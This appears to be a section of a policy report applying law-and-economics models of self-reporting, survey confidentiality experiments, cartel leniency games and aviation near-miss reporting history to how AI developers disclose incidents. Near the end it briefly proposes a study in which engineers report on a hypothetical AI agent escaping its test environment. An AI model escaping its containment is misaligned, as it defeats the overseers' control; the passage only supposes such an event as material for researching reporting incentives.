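Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, begin with a model in which people each decide whether to commit a harmful act. An authority examines a random share p of them and always finds out whether they committed it. A violator it catches pays the full penalty F. A violator who confesses beforehand pays a different penalty, r (a sum of money here, not a share of events), and is not examined. Everyone is risk-neutral, caring only about the average cost, so a one-in-five chance of losing $50 million is as bad to them as losing $10 million for certain.

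A violator then reports only if

r ≤ p × F.

If the probability of detection, p, is 0.2 and the fine, F, is $50 million, a violator who stays silent expects to pay $10 million on average, so reporting saves money only if the fine for those who report, r, is under $10 million. If better detection raises p to 0.5, the expected fine for staying silent rises to $25 million, and a violator would report for a much smaller discount. Stronger detection therefore increases disclosure, as long as there is some discount for reporting. Without one, r equals F, and nobody reports unless detection is certain.

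Leniency need not encourage violations. If the authority sets r at exactly p × F, someone considering the act expects to pay the same amount as before. The authority also saves effort. Suppose 20 of 100 companies break a rule and the authority examines one company in five. Without confessions, it examines 20 companies. If the 20 violators confess, it examines a fifth of the other 80, which is 16. It has to keep examining companies it believes to be innocent, because violators would otherwise have no reason to confess.

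Kaplow and Shavell also consider an authority that knows about an event and is looking for the culprit. The discount should then start large, while there is little evidence, and shrink as evidence accumulates. When OpenAI announced the attack on Hugging Face, the FBI already knew of it, so p was probably high and the company needed little leniency to make disclosure worthwhile. For the incidents that nobody outside OpenAI seems to have known about, p was much lower and the formula predicts silence. The record fits this prediction, but it also fits the innocent explanation that OpenAI was still investigating those incidents.

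California's SB 53 relies on a penalty for not reporting instead of a discount for reporting. If p is 0.2, its maximum fine of $1 million adds only $200,000 to the expected cost of not reporting. That would hardly matter to a company whose report might expose it to tens of millions of dollars in other claims.

Some violators stay silent because the discount for reporting is too small, others because they underestimate the risk or don't realise that they have broken a rule. Kaplow and Shavell add that some know from their circumstances that the authority is unlikely to catch them. Feess and Walzl model this kind of private knowledge in *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting*, where violators learn their own chance of detection after the act and then decide whether to report. Suppose two companies can each report and pay $8 million, or stay silent and risk paying $50 million. A company that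 learns its chance of detection is 0.05 stays silent, because silence costs it $2.5 million on average. If the other company's chance is 0.5, silence costs it $25 million on average, so it reports. Voluntary reports would then consist largely of events that were likely to come out anyway. Companies would also have a reason to wait and see whether anyone had noticed, which outsiders would see as delay.

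### When monitoring creates evidence

A company, unlike a person, has to find out what its own staff have done. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, argued that the threat of punishment can discourage it from finding out. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, restate and extend this argument. They assume a profit-maximising company under strict liability, which makes it pay for its employees' wrongs however hard it tried to prevent them. Monitoring lowers the company's expected penalties by deterring some employees, but it also raises them by making the government more likely to discover the wrongs that employees commit anyway.

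In one example, five employees each break the law once if nobody monitors them, and the government has a one in five chance of detecting each violation. The company therefore expects to pay one penalty. With monitoring, only three employees break the law, but the chance of detection rises to one in two, so the company expects to pay one and a half penalties. Monitoring prevents two violations but leaves the company worse off, even before it pays for the monitoring. The company's loss grows with the size of the penalty. Monitoring adds $5 million to the expected penalties if each violation carries a $10 million penalty, and $25 million if each carries a $50 million penalty.

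Monitoring can instead lower the company's expected penalties. If monitoring cut the wrongs from five to two and raised the probability of detection only to one in three, the company would expect to pay two-thirds of a penalty instead of a whole one. It might then monitor, and a larger penalty would make it more likely to. It would still monitor too little, because it would save only a third of a penalty while society avoided three wrongs. The theory therefore predicts that enforcement discourages monitoring only when monitoring exposes more liability than it prevents.

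This problem can arise even if the company reports nothing. Arlen and Kraakman's argument requires only some risk that the government will obtain what the company has found, for instance by subpoena, and American companies cannot withhold records by claiming a right against self-incrimination. The attorneys general's demand that OpenAI preserve its internal reviews created such a risk.

The argument applies less well to AI developers because monitoring deters employees, who fear getting caught, but a developer cannot count on it to deter its models. Monitoring a model is therefore useful mainly if staff can stop or fix the problems they see. If they are slow to do so, the developer still collects evidence of the problems but does less to prevent them.

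Arlen still supports holding companies liable. In a later work, quoted in Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Turning Corporate Criminals into Corporate Cops*, she argues that liability must be less severe for a company that reported itself and cooperated than for one that did not. Arlen and Kraakman favour a high standard penalty that drops steeply if the company monitors, investigates and reports, but remains large enough to cover the harm.

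### Deciding whether to look at all

In the 1990s the Coors Brewing Company did a costly environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. Coors disclosed the finding, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, write that the state agency would never have known about the violation if Coors had not looked for it.

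Their model concerns a company in Coors's position before the review. The company does not know how much harm it is causing, or what kind, and cannot fix anything until it investigates. An investigation costs money and shows the company all the harm it is causing. It also creates records or prompts an employee to talk, which makes the regulator more likely to find any harm the company doesn't repair.

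Suppose looking for a problem costs $1 million and lets the company avoid $4 million in losses, a gain of $3 million. The written record also raises the chance of a $50 million penalty from 0.1 to 0.2, perhaps for damage that no repair can undo. The added risk is worth

(0.2 − 0.1) × $50 million = $5 million.

This exceeds the $3 million gain, so the company does not look. Looking would benefit society, because a fine only transfers money, while the $4 million loss makes society as a whole worse off. If a use restriction kept the record out of any case against the company, the chance of a penalty would stay at 0.1, and the company would look and come out $3 million ahead.

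Pfaff and Sanchirico identify a further problem that companies had not raised in their public complaints. Suppose a company could repair a $10 million harm for $6 million. If it has looked and knows about the harm, it expects to pay 0.2 × $50 million, or $10 million, so it makes the repair. If it has not looked, it expects to pay only $5 million, which is less than the repair would cost, so it is better off not looking even if looking is free.

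A use restriction would not solve this by itself. The chance of a penalty would stay at 0.1 after the company looked for the problem, so a company that found it would still expect to pay only $5 million and would leave it alone. The penalty in cases built on independent evidence would have to exceed $60 million before the repair saved the company money, and would have to double to $100 million before the company expected to pay for the full $10 million of harm. Arlen and Kraakman similarly argue that use restrictions may require penalties larger than some companies can pay, and that those companies would do too little to prevent harm. Protection that forgives the conduct as well as shielding the record could weaken prevention further. Guerrero and Innes found that sweeping immunity in American states raised toxic pollution, while narrower protections tended to reduce it.

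Pfaff and Sanchirico would prefer to reduce fines for companies that investigate, whether or not they fix what they find. A regulator usually can't observe how hard a company looked, so they suggest inferring this from how the regulator caught it. In their example, the regulator catches 30 per cent of companies that investigate and 15 per cent of those that do not. An incriminating internal document turns up in 70 per cent of the cases against investigators but only 20 per cent of the others. The regulator can then fine a company one and a third times the harm if such a document turned up and eight times the harm if none did. (The article gives the lower figure as one-third, but its probabilities imply one and a third.) Both kinds of company then expect to pay for the harm they caused, and investigating no longer raises a company's expected fine.

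They also propose an extra penalty for harms that a company would have fixed if it had known about them. New York's 72-hour deadline does not penalize this ignorance, because it starts only once a developer has the facts.

### Why the models do not conflict

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, violators already know what they have done, as Pfaff and Sanchirico point out in a footnote. Kaplow and Shavell's result is therefore about whether a company reports a violation it knows of, while Pfaff and Sanchirico's is about whether it looks for violations in the first place, and both can hold for the same company.

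In the self-audit example, suppose the violation exists, so the only uncertainty is whether the company will find it. If the company does not look, it expects to pay $5 million. If it looks and stays silent, it expects to pay $10 million less the $3 million gain, or $7 million. If it looks and reports, it pays r less $3 million. Looking is therefore worthwhile only if r is under $8 million, while a company that already has the record will report if r is under $10 million.

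| Penalty after reporting | Company that already knows | Company that has not looked |
|---|---|---|
| Under $8 million | Reports | Looks, then reports |
| $8 million to $10 million | Reports | Does not look |
| Over $10 million | Stays silent | Does not look |

In the middle row, leniency would produce more reports, and the authority might judge its policy a success even though other companies were deliberately avoiding learning about their own problems.

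The source of the extra detection also matters. Suppose outside researchers or victims' logs raise the chance of a penalty by 0.1 whether or not the company has looked for violations. A company that knows about its violation will now report if r is under $15 million, and one that doesn't know will look if r is under $13 million. Suppose instead that investigators get better at extracting internal records, so that the chance rises to 0.3 for a company that has looked and stays at 0.1 for one that hasn't. The reporting threshold again rises to $15 million, but the threshold for looking stays at $8 million. Without leniency, looking now adds $10 million of legal risk instead of $5 million. Subpoenas for internal reviews can therefore increase reports of known violations while discouraging companies from looking for unknown ones.

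### What the models leave out

Employees and their employer face different risks. Pfaff and Sanchirico treat the company as a single decision-maker, but an engineer who writes down a mistake may lose their job over it while the company receives the leniency. Under the kind of use restriction that Arlen and Kraakman analyse, prosecutors could use the company's findings against its staff but not against the company. Staff who expect this may keep problems from their managers, leaving the company with nothing to report. But employees who did nothing wrong may reveal an incident. If 20 people know about it and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is about 18 per cent, close to the 0.2 used above.

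In the models, a single authority also controls every penalty. In the United States, a developer may face several federal agencies, 50 state attorneys general and any number of private plaintiffs, and none of them can promise leniency on behalf of the rest. Suppose an attorney general could impose a $50 million penalty and other claimants could recover another $40 million if they learned the facts. If there is a 0.2 chance that everything comes out, the expected cost of silence is 0.2 × $90 million, or $18 million. Now suppose the attorney general would forgive the whole $50 million in exchange for a report. If the other claimants can read the report and win, reporting costs $40 million, so the company stays silent. If confidentiality reduces their chance of learning the facts to 0.25, the expected cost of reporting falls to $10 million and the company comes forward, because confidentiality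 reduces its exposure to the claims that the attorney general can't forgive.

Arlen and Kraakman call for better coordination of civil and criminal liability, because companies respond to their total liability. They also doubt that companies would trust even one authority to ignore what it had learned and do the hard work of rebuilding the case from other evidence. Some promises are not firm. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) describes the US Environmental Protection Agency's offer of lower penalties for self-disclosure as technically a guideline for how officials use their discretion.

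In practice, companies and authorities also deal with each other repeatedly. Using a voluntary report in court may discourage many later reports, so concern for its reputation could restrain an authority from doing so. Arlen and Kraakman discuss reputation in a different relationship, between a company and its employees. They find that it works only if the relationship has no fixed end and each side can see what the other did. By the same logic, an official who is about to leave office has less to lose by using a report against the company that made it, and a developer can't easily tell whether a tip-off or its own report started an investigation. Reporting also affects the company's reputation. It may earn trust, but the publicity can do more harm than the fine.

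Near misses fit the models worst, because many of them break no law, which leaves no penalty to reduce in return for a report. Where no law requires a report, a company also faces no penalty for staying silent, so even a slight risk could deter it from reporting. Reporting does carry a risk, because if an accident follows, the report proves that the company knew of the danger. Pfaff and Sanchirico note that criminal provisions on the environment typically treat a company more harshly if it knew about a harm and failed to fix it.

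Finally, people may not make decisions as the formulas assume. In *Deterring Corporate Crime* (2022), Arlen and Kornhauser list narrow self-interest and full rational deliberation among the assumptions of classical deterrence theory, and propose a theory based more on evidence. It is unclear whether more realistic assumptions would predict more disclosure or less. People who dislike risk would pay somewhat more than p × F to avoid a gamble, which favours reporting. But Arlen and Kraakman cite evidence that a likely small fine deters people more than an unlikely large one. Reporting usually brings a smaller but nearly certain loss, so people may be more deterred from reporting than from staying silent.

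### Predictions

Researchers have tested some of these ideas in laboratories and in records of companies' disclosures. The models, with the additions above, imply that:

- Reports of known violations will rise when outsiders become more likely to discover them, provided that reporting earns a meaningful discount.
- Leniency from one authority will have little effect if others can still use the report.
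- Voluntary reports will over-represent events that were about to come out, and many will arrive soon after the risk of discovery jumps.
- Companies will confess to lesser violations more readily than to serious ones. Pfaff and Sanchirico expect some to do so in the hope that the regulator will look no further. In a version of Kaplow and Shavell's model with acts of differing severity, the authority therefore has to keep examining people who admit only to minor ones.
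- Enforcement that relies on internal records will reduce monitoring and record-keeping before it reduces reports. Counts of reports could hold steady, or even rise, while companies look less.
- A use restriction will increase searching more than it increases reports of violations that companies already know about.
- Near-miss reports will respond more strongly to protection, and to its loss, than reports of events that the law requires people to disclose.

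## Experiments on confidentiality and fear of enforcement

The economic models predict that people will disclose more if what they disclose cannot add to their own penalties. Real cases rarely test this well, because companies that get protection usually differ in other ways from companies that don't. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to receive a promise or a warning, so a clear difference in what the groups then disclose is probably due to the promise or warning. Most of these experiments involve surveys, because statistical agencies have long worried that people hold back when they think another part of government will see their answers.

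### Promises of confidentiality

Singer, Von Thurn and Miller (1995), in *Confidentiality Assurances and Response*, combined the results of earlier experiments to see whether stronger promises of confidentiality made people more likely to respond to surveys. They found that in general the promises did not help, but that they had a small, statistically significant benefit when the survey asked for sensitive data.

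An experiment by Singer (1978) suggests that a promise of confidentiality matters mainly to people who have something to lose by answering. Few participants skipped any questions, and the only questions that more than 3 per cent skipped were about their behaviour, not their attitudes. People who had been promised absolute confidentiality skipped those questions less often than the other groups did.

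Elaborate promises of confidentiality can make people less willing to disclose information. Mayer (2002), in *Privacy and Confidentiality Research and the U.S. Census Bureau*, describes three experiments by Singer, Hippler and Schwarz on surveys about ordinary subjects. People who read a more elaborate assurance were less willing to take part, apparently because they inferred that the questions would be difficult or embarrassing. Mayer also describes a telephone survey by Frey in which people who were reminded partway through that their answers were confidential then refused to answer questions about income more often than people who got no reminder. A regulator that opened a routine inquiry with a page of legal protections might cause similar alarm, although a company's lawyers would probably read the protections instead of guessing what they implied.

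Some people don't believe promises of confidentiality. When Singer asked the public in the 1980s whether such a promise would make people more willing to give interviews, almost three-quarters thought it would. Of those who disagreed, 44 per cent said it was because nothing guaranteed that anyone would keep the promise.

A legal duty to respond can raise response rates more than a promise of confidentiality. Dillman, Singer and colleagues (1996) sent census forms to 30,000 American households and varied both the confidentiality assurance and the appeal for a reply. The choice of assurance made no difference, but a notice that the law required a response raised the completion rate significantly, even when it appeared only on the envelope. However, the form asked for basic facts that most people had no reason to hide, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether a duty to report would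 work as well on a company whose answer could incriminate it.

### Spelling out the harm

*Experimental Studies of Disclosure Risk, Disclosure Harm, Topic Sensitivity, and Survey Participation* (Couper, Singer and colleagues, 2010) tested warnings about disclosure instead of promises of confidentiality. The researchers mailed 8,000 people in the United States a questionnaire about sexual behaviour, personal finances, work or leisure. Some cover letters gave a one in ten chance that somebody would connect the person's name with their answers, and others gave a chance of one in a million. Half of each kind also listed possible harms, such as an insurer learning of a disease and raising its price. A fifth group read nothing about risk or harm.

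| Cover letter | Share of people who returned the questionnaire |
|---|---|
| One in ten, harms listed | 24.0% |
| One in ten, no harms listed | 31.9% |
| One in a million, harms listed | 28.7% |
| One in a million, no harms listed | 29.9% |
| No mention of risk or harm | 28.6% |

Overall, about 26 per cent of people replied to letters that listed harms and 31 per cent to letters that gave only a probability. The probability had no significant effect of its own, and Couper and colleagues conclude that people respond to the harm but ignore the probability.

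In the table, however, listing the harms cut returns by 7.9 points when the risk was one in ten, but by only 1.2 points when it was one in a million. The article does not report a test of this difference, but a rough calculation from its figures suggests that chance would rarely produce one so large. People may therefore pay attention to the probability once they have a specific harm in mind, which is roughly what Kaplow and Shavell's p × F implies. This pattern was noticed after the fact, so it needs a new experiment to confirm it.

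The subject of the survey affected return rates more than any warning did. Only 18 per cent of people returned the questionnaire on finances and 22 per cent the one on sex, compared with 33 per cent for work and 41 per cent for leisure. Couper and colleagues suggest that a sensitive subject already brings the possible harms to mind, so spelling them out adds little. An AI developer that receives a letter from an attorney general about a security breach is probably already thinking about the possible harms too.

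In a companion experiment, the researchers showed imaginary survey invitations to online volunteers and analysed answers from 4,603 of them. One named harm was that the tax authority might discover that the person had cheated and fine them. For sensitive subjects, a one in ten risk with a named harm lowered people's stated willingness to take part by about half a point on a 0 to 10 scale. This figure combines the tax example with one about sexual infidelity, so it does not isolate the effect of fear of enforcement.

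Being traceable can discourage people from responding even if nobody mentions a harm. Perneger, Cullati and colleagues surveyed doctors and nurses about regret, a sensitive subject in medicine, and numbered the return envelopes. Of those who got numbered envelopes, 23.1 per cent explicitly refused, compared with 17.5 per cent of those who got unnumbered ones. The researchers added the unnumbered group after noticing how many people were refusing, so the two groups did not receive the survey at the same time. But when they pooled this comparison with six other experiments, numbering still reduced response by 2.4 per cent, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 4.4. De-identification therefore seems to increase response slightly among clinicians.

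### Asking about citizenship

In March 2018 the US government announced that the 2020 census would ask whether each member of a household was a citizen. Federal law bars officials from using census answers against the people who give them, and Representative Moran's bill would create the same kind of use restriction for AI developers. Many people doubt the census protection. Mayer lists focus groups from the 1970s to the 1990s in which participants did not believe the census was confidential or feared that agencies would share its data.

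In *Sensitive Questions, Spillover Effects, and Asking about Citizenship on the US Census* (2022), Baum, Dietrich and colleagues gave 9,035 members of an online panel a questionnaire modelled on the census form. A random half had to answer the citizenship question for everyone in their household. They skipped 30.0 per cent of the later questions, compared with 26.9 per cent in the other half, a difference of 3.15 points.

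The differences between subgroups suggest that people feared immigration enforcement. Among Hispanic people born in Mexico or Central America, the citizenship question raised the share of questions skipped from 9.0 to 19.2 per cent. Among those born in Puerto Rico or Cuba, most of whom are citizens, the share rose by less than one percentage point, which could easily be chance. If the question had merely irritated or bored people, both groups should have reacted similarly.

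People also changed what they said about others in their household. Hispanic respondents who had to answer the citizenship question identified 53.4 per cent of their household members as Hispanic, compared with 59.4 per cent among those who did not have to answer it. Some probably left relatives off the form, and others may have listed them but not as Hispanic. After adjusting for the make-up of the panel, Baum and colleagues estimated that the question would have reduced the number of Hispanic people counted in the census by about 6 million, or 12 per cent.

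The experiment also included something close to a notice of dual-purpose outreach. Independently of the citizenship question, half the participants read on their consent form that the researchers would share their responses with the Census Bureau. They skipped more of the first four questions than other participants, but not significantly more of the later ones. This is weak evidence about dual-purpose requests because the notice named a statistical agency, not one that enforces immigration law. Baum and colleagues also say that the version of the survey their panel provider approved made the notice's effects hard to test.

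#### The Census Bureau's field test

The government ran a much larger experiment in the summer of 2019. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *2019 Census Test Report*, it sent forms to 480,000 addresses and included the citizenship question on a random half of them. The response rate was 51.5 per cent with the question and 52.0 per cent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The Bureau had chosen the sample size to detect a difference of half a percentage point (Federal Register, 2019), so an effect of this size was at the limit of what the test could establish.

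In areas where more than half the residents were Latino, the response rate was significantly lower with the citizenship question, by 1.1 percentage points, according to MPR News' *Census Bureau finds Latinos, Asians sensitive to now-blocked citizenship question* (2019).

The two experiments' results seem to differ partly because they measured different things. The Bureau's main result was the share of households that replied, whereas Baum and colleagues measured how much people left blank or left out once they had started. Both studies also recorded how many people were listed as Hispanic, and on that outcome the results are closer. In the Bureau's test, the share of respondents who identified as Hispanic fell from 12.0 to 11.4 per cent, a relative drop of about 5 per cent, which is less than half the 12 per cent drop that Baum and colleagues projected.

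Averaging hid much of the remaining effect. In *Citizenship Question Effects on Household Survey Response*, Brown and Heggeness (2024) matched the Bureau's addresses to tax and other administrative records, which showed who lived there even if nobody replied. Some households included a person who paid tax under a number issued to noncitizens who cannot get a Social Security number, many of whom probably lack legal status. Response from these households was 11.1 per cent lower when the survey included the citizenship question, falling from 27.5 per cent to about 24.4 per cent. Response was 5.7 per cent lower from households with a Latin American-born noncitizen who had a Social Security number. The first group was the most affected but made up only 2.4 per cent of the sample, so its reaction lowered the national response rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

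Brown and Heggeness also found that people who did respond disclosed less. Online respondents first stated how many people lived in the household and then gave details of each. With the citizenship question on the form, the gap between the number they stated and the number they described grew by 36 per cent, and people abandoned the form 54 per cent more often. Both problems were rare without the question. Households made up entirely of US-born white Americans also abandoned the form more often, so protest or annoyance must explain some of the increase.

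Timing may have weakened the effect too. The Supreme Court ruled against the question on 27 June 2019, two weeks after the test began, and the government dropped it on 2 July, while households were still replying. NPR (2019) reported that Bureau officials acknowledged that public opinion about the dispute may have influenced the results. The test may also have missed the people most afraid of the question, if they had stopped answering any census form after the 2018 announcement. Brown and Heggeness looked for signs of this in an annual survey that already asked about citizenship and found weak support for it at best.

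Fear of prosecution could seriously deter the few AI developers with the most to fear, even if the total number of reports stays stable. If most developers have nothing embarrassing to report, an average across all of them will barely reflect the effect on the one that does. A count of reports would also not reveal that a developer filed on time but left out the worst part, just as a count of census forms does not reveal that someone left a relative off the form.

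### Confessing to a violation in the laboratory

Economists have studied confession, which surveys rarely involve, by letting students form illegal cartels in the laboratory. In Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues' *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (2008; revised and published in a journal in 2012), 390 people in Stockholm and Rome played companies competing in pairs. Pairs could discuss prices before setting them, and those that did counted as cartels. In three of the game's four versions, a cartel had a one in ten chance of being detected each period, with a fine of 200 points for each member. Either member could also report the cartel.

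The versions differed in how they treated a cartel member who reported. Under plain fines, that member paid the full 200 points, as did the other member. Under leniency, a member who reported alone paid nothing. Under the reward rule, a member who reported alone paid nothing and also received the other's fine. In the fourth version, cartels were legal.

| Rule | Pairs without a cartel that formed one, per period | Cartels that a member reported | Average share of pairs in a cartel |
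|---|---|---|---|
| Cartels legal | 71.6% | Not possible | 96.1% |
| Fines only | 31.5% | 9.2% | 58.3% |
| Leniency | 17.8% | 50.7% | 26.4% |
| Reward | 22.0% | 93.7% | 23.0% |

Leniency raised the rate of reporting more than fivefold, as the self-reporting model would predict. Cartel members who stayed silent lost an average of 20 points per period, so confessing wasn't worthwhile if they had to pay 200, but it was if they could confess for free. There were also fewer cartels under leniency than under fines alone. The experimenters could see every cartel, including unreported ones, so they could measure the rate of reporting directly instead of inferring it from a count.

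The motives behind the reports make the result harder to apply to an AI developer. Under plain fines, many players who reported were punishing a partner. Players whose partner alone had undercut the agreed price reported the cartel 29 per cent of the time, although doing so cost them 200 points. Under leniency, players who undercut their partner usually reported the cartel in the same move, before the partner could find out and report first. So leniency worked largely because each player knew that the other could confess. A developer that hides its own incident has no partner who might report it first, although an employee or a victim who knows about it could.

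More confession did not always lead to lower prices. Average prices were lower under leniency than under fines alone, but no lower than when cartels were legal, because the cartels that survived were more stable. Only rewards brought prices down to the competitive level. Results like these also depend on how the game is designed. Bigoni and colleagues note that Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten had earlier used a game that participants played only once, and found that rewards deterred no more cartels than leniency did.

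### From students and households to companies

These experiments assigned rules or forms to people at random, so the effects are unlikely to reflect pre-existing differences between the groups. They show that some people disclose less when they can picture a specific harm to themselves, and that people confess more often when confessing has little downside. The size of either effect for an AI company is much less certain.

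The stakes were tiny. In the cartel game, 200 points were worth one euro, so a convicted player lost about the price of a cup of coffee, and nobody lost a career or faced an injunction. Larger stakes would probably make people more guarded, but they would also make leniency worth more, and the experiments do not show which effect would grow faster.

The authority in the cartel game was a computer program that always granted leniency as promised, which real officials may not do. Survey respondents usually dealt with the researchers only once, so they could not learn from experience whether the researchers kept their promise of confidentiality. Developers, by contrast, deal with the same authorities year after year.

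Companies also have lawyers, who could make them more or less willing to disclose. A lawyer can tell a binding limit on how information may be used from a vague assurance, so a company might trust a statute that a frightened household would not. But a lawyer would also notice if the statute didn't cover private lawsuits or another state's attorney general, and might advise silence where an ordinary person would have talked.

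None of these experiments compared how clinicians, pilots or engineers report their own mistakes under punitive and non-punitive rules, and none involved AI staff or security researchers. Such a test would not be hard to run. Researchers could show several hundred engineers the same account of an AI agent escaping its test environment and ask each of them to write a report. They could tell a random half that the report would go to a body with no power to punish, tell the other half that the state attorney general would receive a copy, and then compare the reports.

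## Before-and-after studies of reporting in aviation and medicine

Until somebody runs an experiment like that on engineers, the nearest evidence comes from industries where officials changed the protection for people who report incidents and somebody counted reports before and after. People in these cases can face real penalties, such as a pilot losing a licence or an air traffic controller getting a criminal record. But new protection usually arrives with new forms, new duties and a publicity campaign, any of which could also change the number of reports. Aviation has the most cases. Safety specialists have repeated several of them for decades, and some of the figures are hard to trace to an original count.

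### Immunity for near-collision reports, 1968 to 1971

In February 1956 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then made American aviation rules, offered immunity from discipline to pilots who reported near-collisions. It promised to keep their names confidential but could still punish violations it learned about in other ways, according to *FAA History Lesson* (2008), a Get the Flick blog series that reprints the official chronology of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

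The FAA later made a broader offer. Its *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968) announced a one-year study starting on 1 January 1968 and promised no enforcement or other adverse action against pilots, controllers or anyone else involved in a reported near-collision. The last renewal, in *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969), extended the offer to the end of 1971, and the FAA then let the immunity lapse. Its *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) told pilots that the agency still wanted their reports and would respond with correction rather than discipline.

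Reports may well have collapsed after the FAA revoked the immunity, as the usual account holds, but the size of the drop is unknown. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, wrote that the FAA revoked the immunity after about a year, that the volume of reports "fell dramatically", and that the agency abandoned the scheme because it was learning so little. Eisenbraun's source was testimony to a 1979 congressional hearing, where most of the witnesses were trying to save a later immunity. Eisenbraun gives no number of reports for any year, and neither does the circular that ended the immunity. The timing is also wrong, since the FAA's own circulars show that the immunity lasted four years. Someone may have confused the planned length of the study with how long the policy lasted.

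*Aviation Safety* (Moore 1987), a report for Congress, describes how the FAA lost track of near-collision reports in the early 1980s. The agency entered a report in its database only after an inspector had investigated it, but some reports were never investigated and others never reached headquarters. After a consumer group obtained the raw field reports, the FAA raised its total for 1983 from 286 to 475 and its total for 1984 from 299 to 589, so the original figures had left out 40 to 50 per cent of the reports that pilots had filed. During this period the agency had cited a fall in near-collisions as a sign that flying remained safe after the government fired most of its controllers in 1981, but reports had been rising. A published count can therefore fall because of how an agency handles the reports it receives, even when people are filing more of them.

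In a circular on its next reporting programme, the FAA wrote that its experience with near-collisions had shown that people's willingness to report depended largely on whether it could keep them anonymous. It had offered both confidentiality and immunity, so the episode cannot show which mattered more. Pilots' and controllers' groups also complained about the FAA's use of their data, believing that it had manipulated or left out some of what they had provided for the study.

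### From the FAA to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* recounts that another airline's crew had misunderstood the same air traffic instruction six weeks earlier and barely missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no other airline heard about the near miss.

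The FAA responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting Program, which began on 1 May 1975 and accepted reports of any hazard. It waived discipline for pilots and controllers who reported promptly, except in cases of "reckless operations, criminal offenses, gross negligence, willful misconduct, and accidents", according to Get the Flick. Few people reported, and most aviation organisations opposed the programme because they did not trust the FAA to both collect the reports and punish violations.

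In April 1976 the FAA handed the job of collecting reports to NASA, whose scientists had been studying human error in flying. The renamed Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) kept a waiver of discipline with much the same exclusions. Pilots' and controllers' organisations agreed to recommend it to their members once the FAA agreed to remove airline names and aircraft makes from the database.

Eisenbraun says reports then rose about tenfold, but again relies on the 1979 hearing and gives no baseline. The later figure is better documented, since NASA's first quarterly report, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, records 1,464 reports in three months. If the tenfold increase is accurate, the FAA had been getting about 150 a quarter. The system's designers had expected 2,000 reports a year and received more than 5,000.

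This transfer is especially informative because a waiver of discipline existed both before and after it, so the waiver cannot explain most of the rise. Reports now went to a body that could not punish anyone, the database revealed less about where they came from, and the reporters' own organisations vouched for the system. These changes happened at once, so their relative importance is impossible to estimate.

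### What happens to a report

Eisenbraun describes how NASA handled reports in the system's early years:

1. The reporter fills in a form with a detachable strip for a name and contact details, and sends it to NASA.
2. A pilot or a lawyer with aviation experience checks it for evidence of a crime or an accident. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, with a copy to the FAA. These are the only reports that leave NASA with the name attached.
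3. Staff also look for urgent hazards, but not for breaches of the aviation regulations.
4. An analyst telephones the reporter if the account is unclear. In 1979 about 16 per cent of reports needed a call, and analysts reached about 70 per cent of those reporters.
5. The analyst returns the strip to the reporter, who can use it as proof of filing, and blacks out anything else that could identify them. NASA aimed to finish this within 72 hours of receiving the report.
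6. Staff enter the de-identified report in a database and destroy the original within 45 days.

NASA keeps the name for a few days because the telephone call in step 4 would not be possible with an anonymous tip. After returning the strip, NASA no longer has a name that an investigator could demand. By 1979 the system had handled more than 17,000 reports without a breach of confidentiality.

The waiver of penalty is a separate protection. Originally, a report filed within five days stopped the FAA from disciplining anyone involved in the event, including people who had not reported. In March 1979, the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, proposed abolishing the waiver. He told Congress that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977 but that immunity had blocked another 116. He also complained that one airline gave its pilots blank forms and told them to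 file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

After protests from pilots, controllers and a congressional subcommittee, the FAA kept a narrower waiver. It now covered only the person who filed the report, and they had to prove that they had sent it within ten days of the violation and had no earlier violation since the programme began. The FAA could still investigate and record a violation, but it would not fine the reporter or suspend their licence. A separate regulation barred the FAA from using the report itself in disciplinary proceedings, except in cases involving crimes or accidents.

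The current rules are similar. Dyer explains in *Aviation Safety and Reporting System (ASRS) in Jeopardy* that a pilot must report within ten days, that the violation must be inadvertent and not criminal, and that a pilot can use the waiver only once every five years. The system still excludes accidents.

### How much the waiver mattered

Reports rose over the longer term, although Bond's opponents had warned that weakening the waiver could cause them to fall sharply. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) gives an annual total of about 32,000 by the late 1990s, and a later paper, *ASRS*, gives a cumulative total of more than 558,000 by about 2002. The 1997 paper also gives a starting level of about 3,000 a year, which is hard to reconcile with NASA's figure of 1,464 for the first quarter alone. The increase was about sixfold from the late 1970s, when there were 5,000 or more reports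 a year.

This growth makes it unlikely that the 1979 change did lasting damage, but it does not show that the change had no effect, because air traffic also grew over those two decades and more people learned of the system. The new rule may also have inflated the count, since a co-pilot could no longer rely on the captain's report and had to send a separate one about the same event. Eisenbraun predicted this in 1980.

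Figures from the 1979 hearing suggest that the original waiver, which offered near-complete immunity, did not bring most suspected violators forward. The system's managers looked at about 3,300 enquiries in which the FAA had asked whether a report existed on an event it was investigating, and found one in 175 cases, or about 5 per cent. Nobody had sent a report in the other 95 per cent, although a single form from anyone involved could have ended most of those cases. Some of the people involved probably did not realise that they had broken a rule, and others may not have known about the system.

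Only about 3 per cent of all reports concerned matters that the FAA was pursuing. Nearly everyone else turned out not to need the waiver, but they could not have known that when they reported, and they may have valued it as insurance. Many also had little to confess, since Bond said that observers or third parties had reported six in ten of the incidents involving human error.

A pilot's recent account shows why the motives for reporting are hard to separate. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina describes briefly flying into restricted airspace after another transmission blocked part of a controller's instruction, and then reporting it. Accascina's reasons for trusting the system were that NASA could not punish, that it protected the reporter's identity, and that prompt filing brought limited immunity.

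### Denmark's law of 2001

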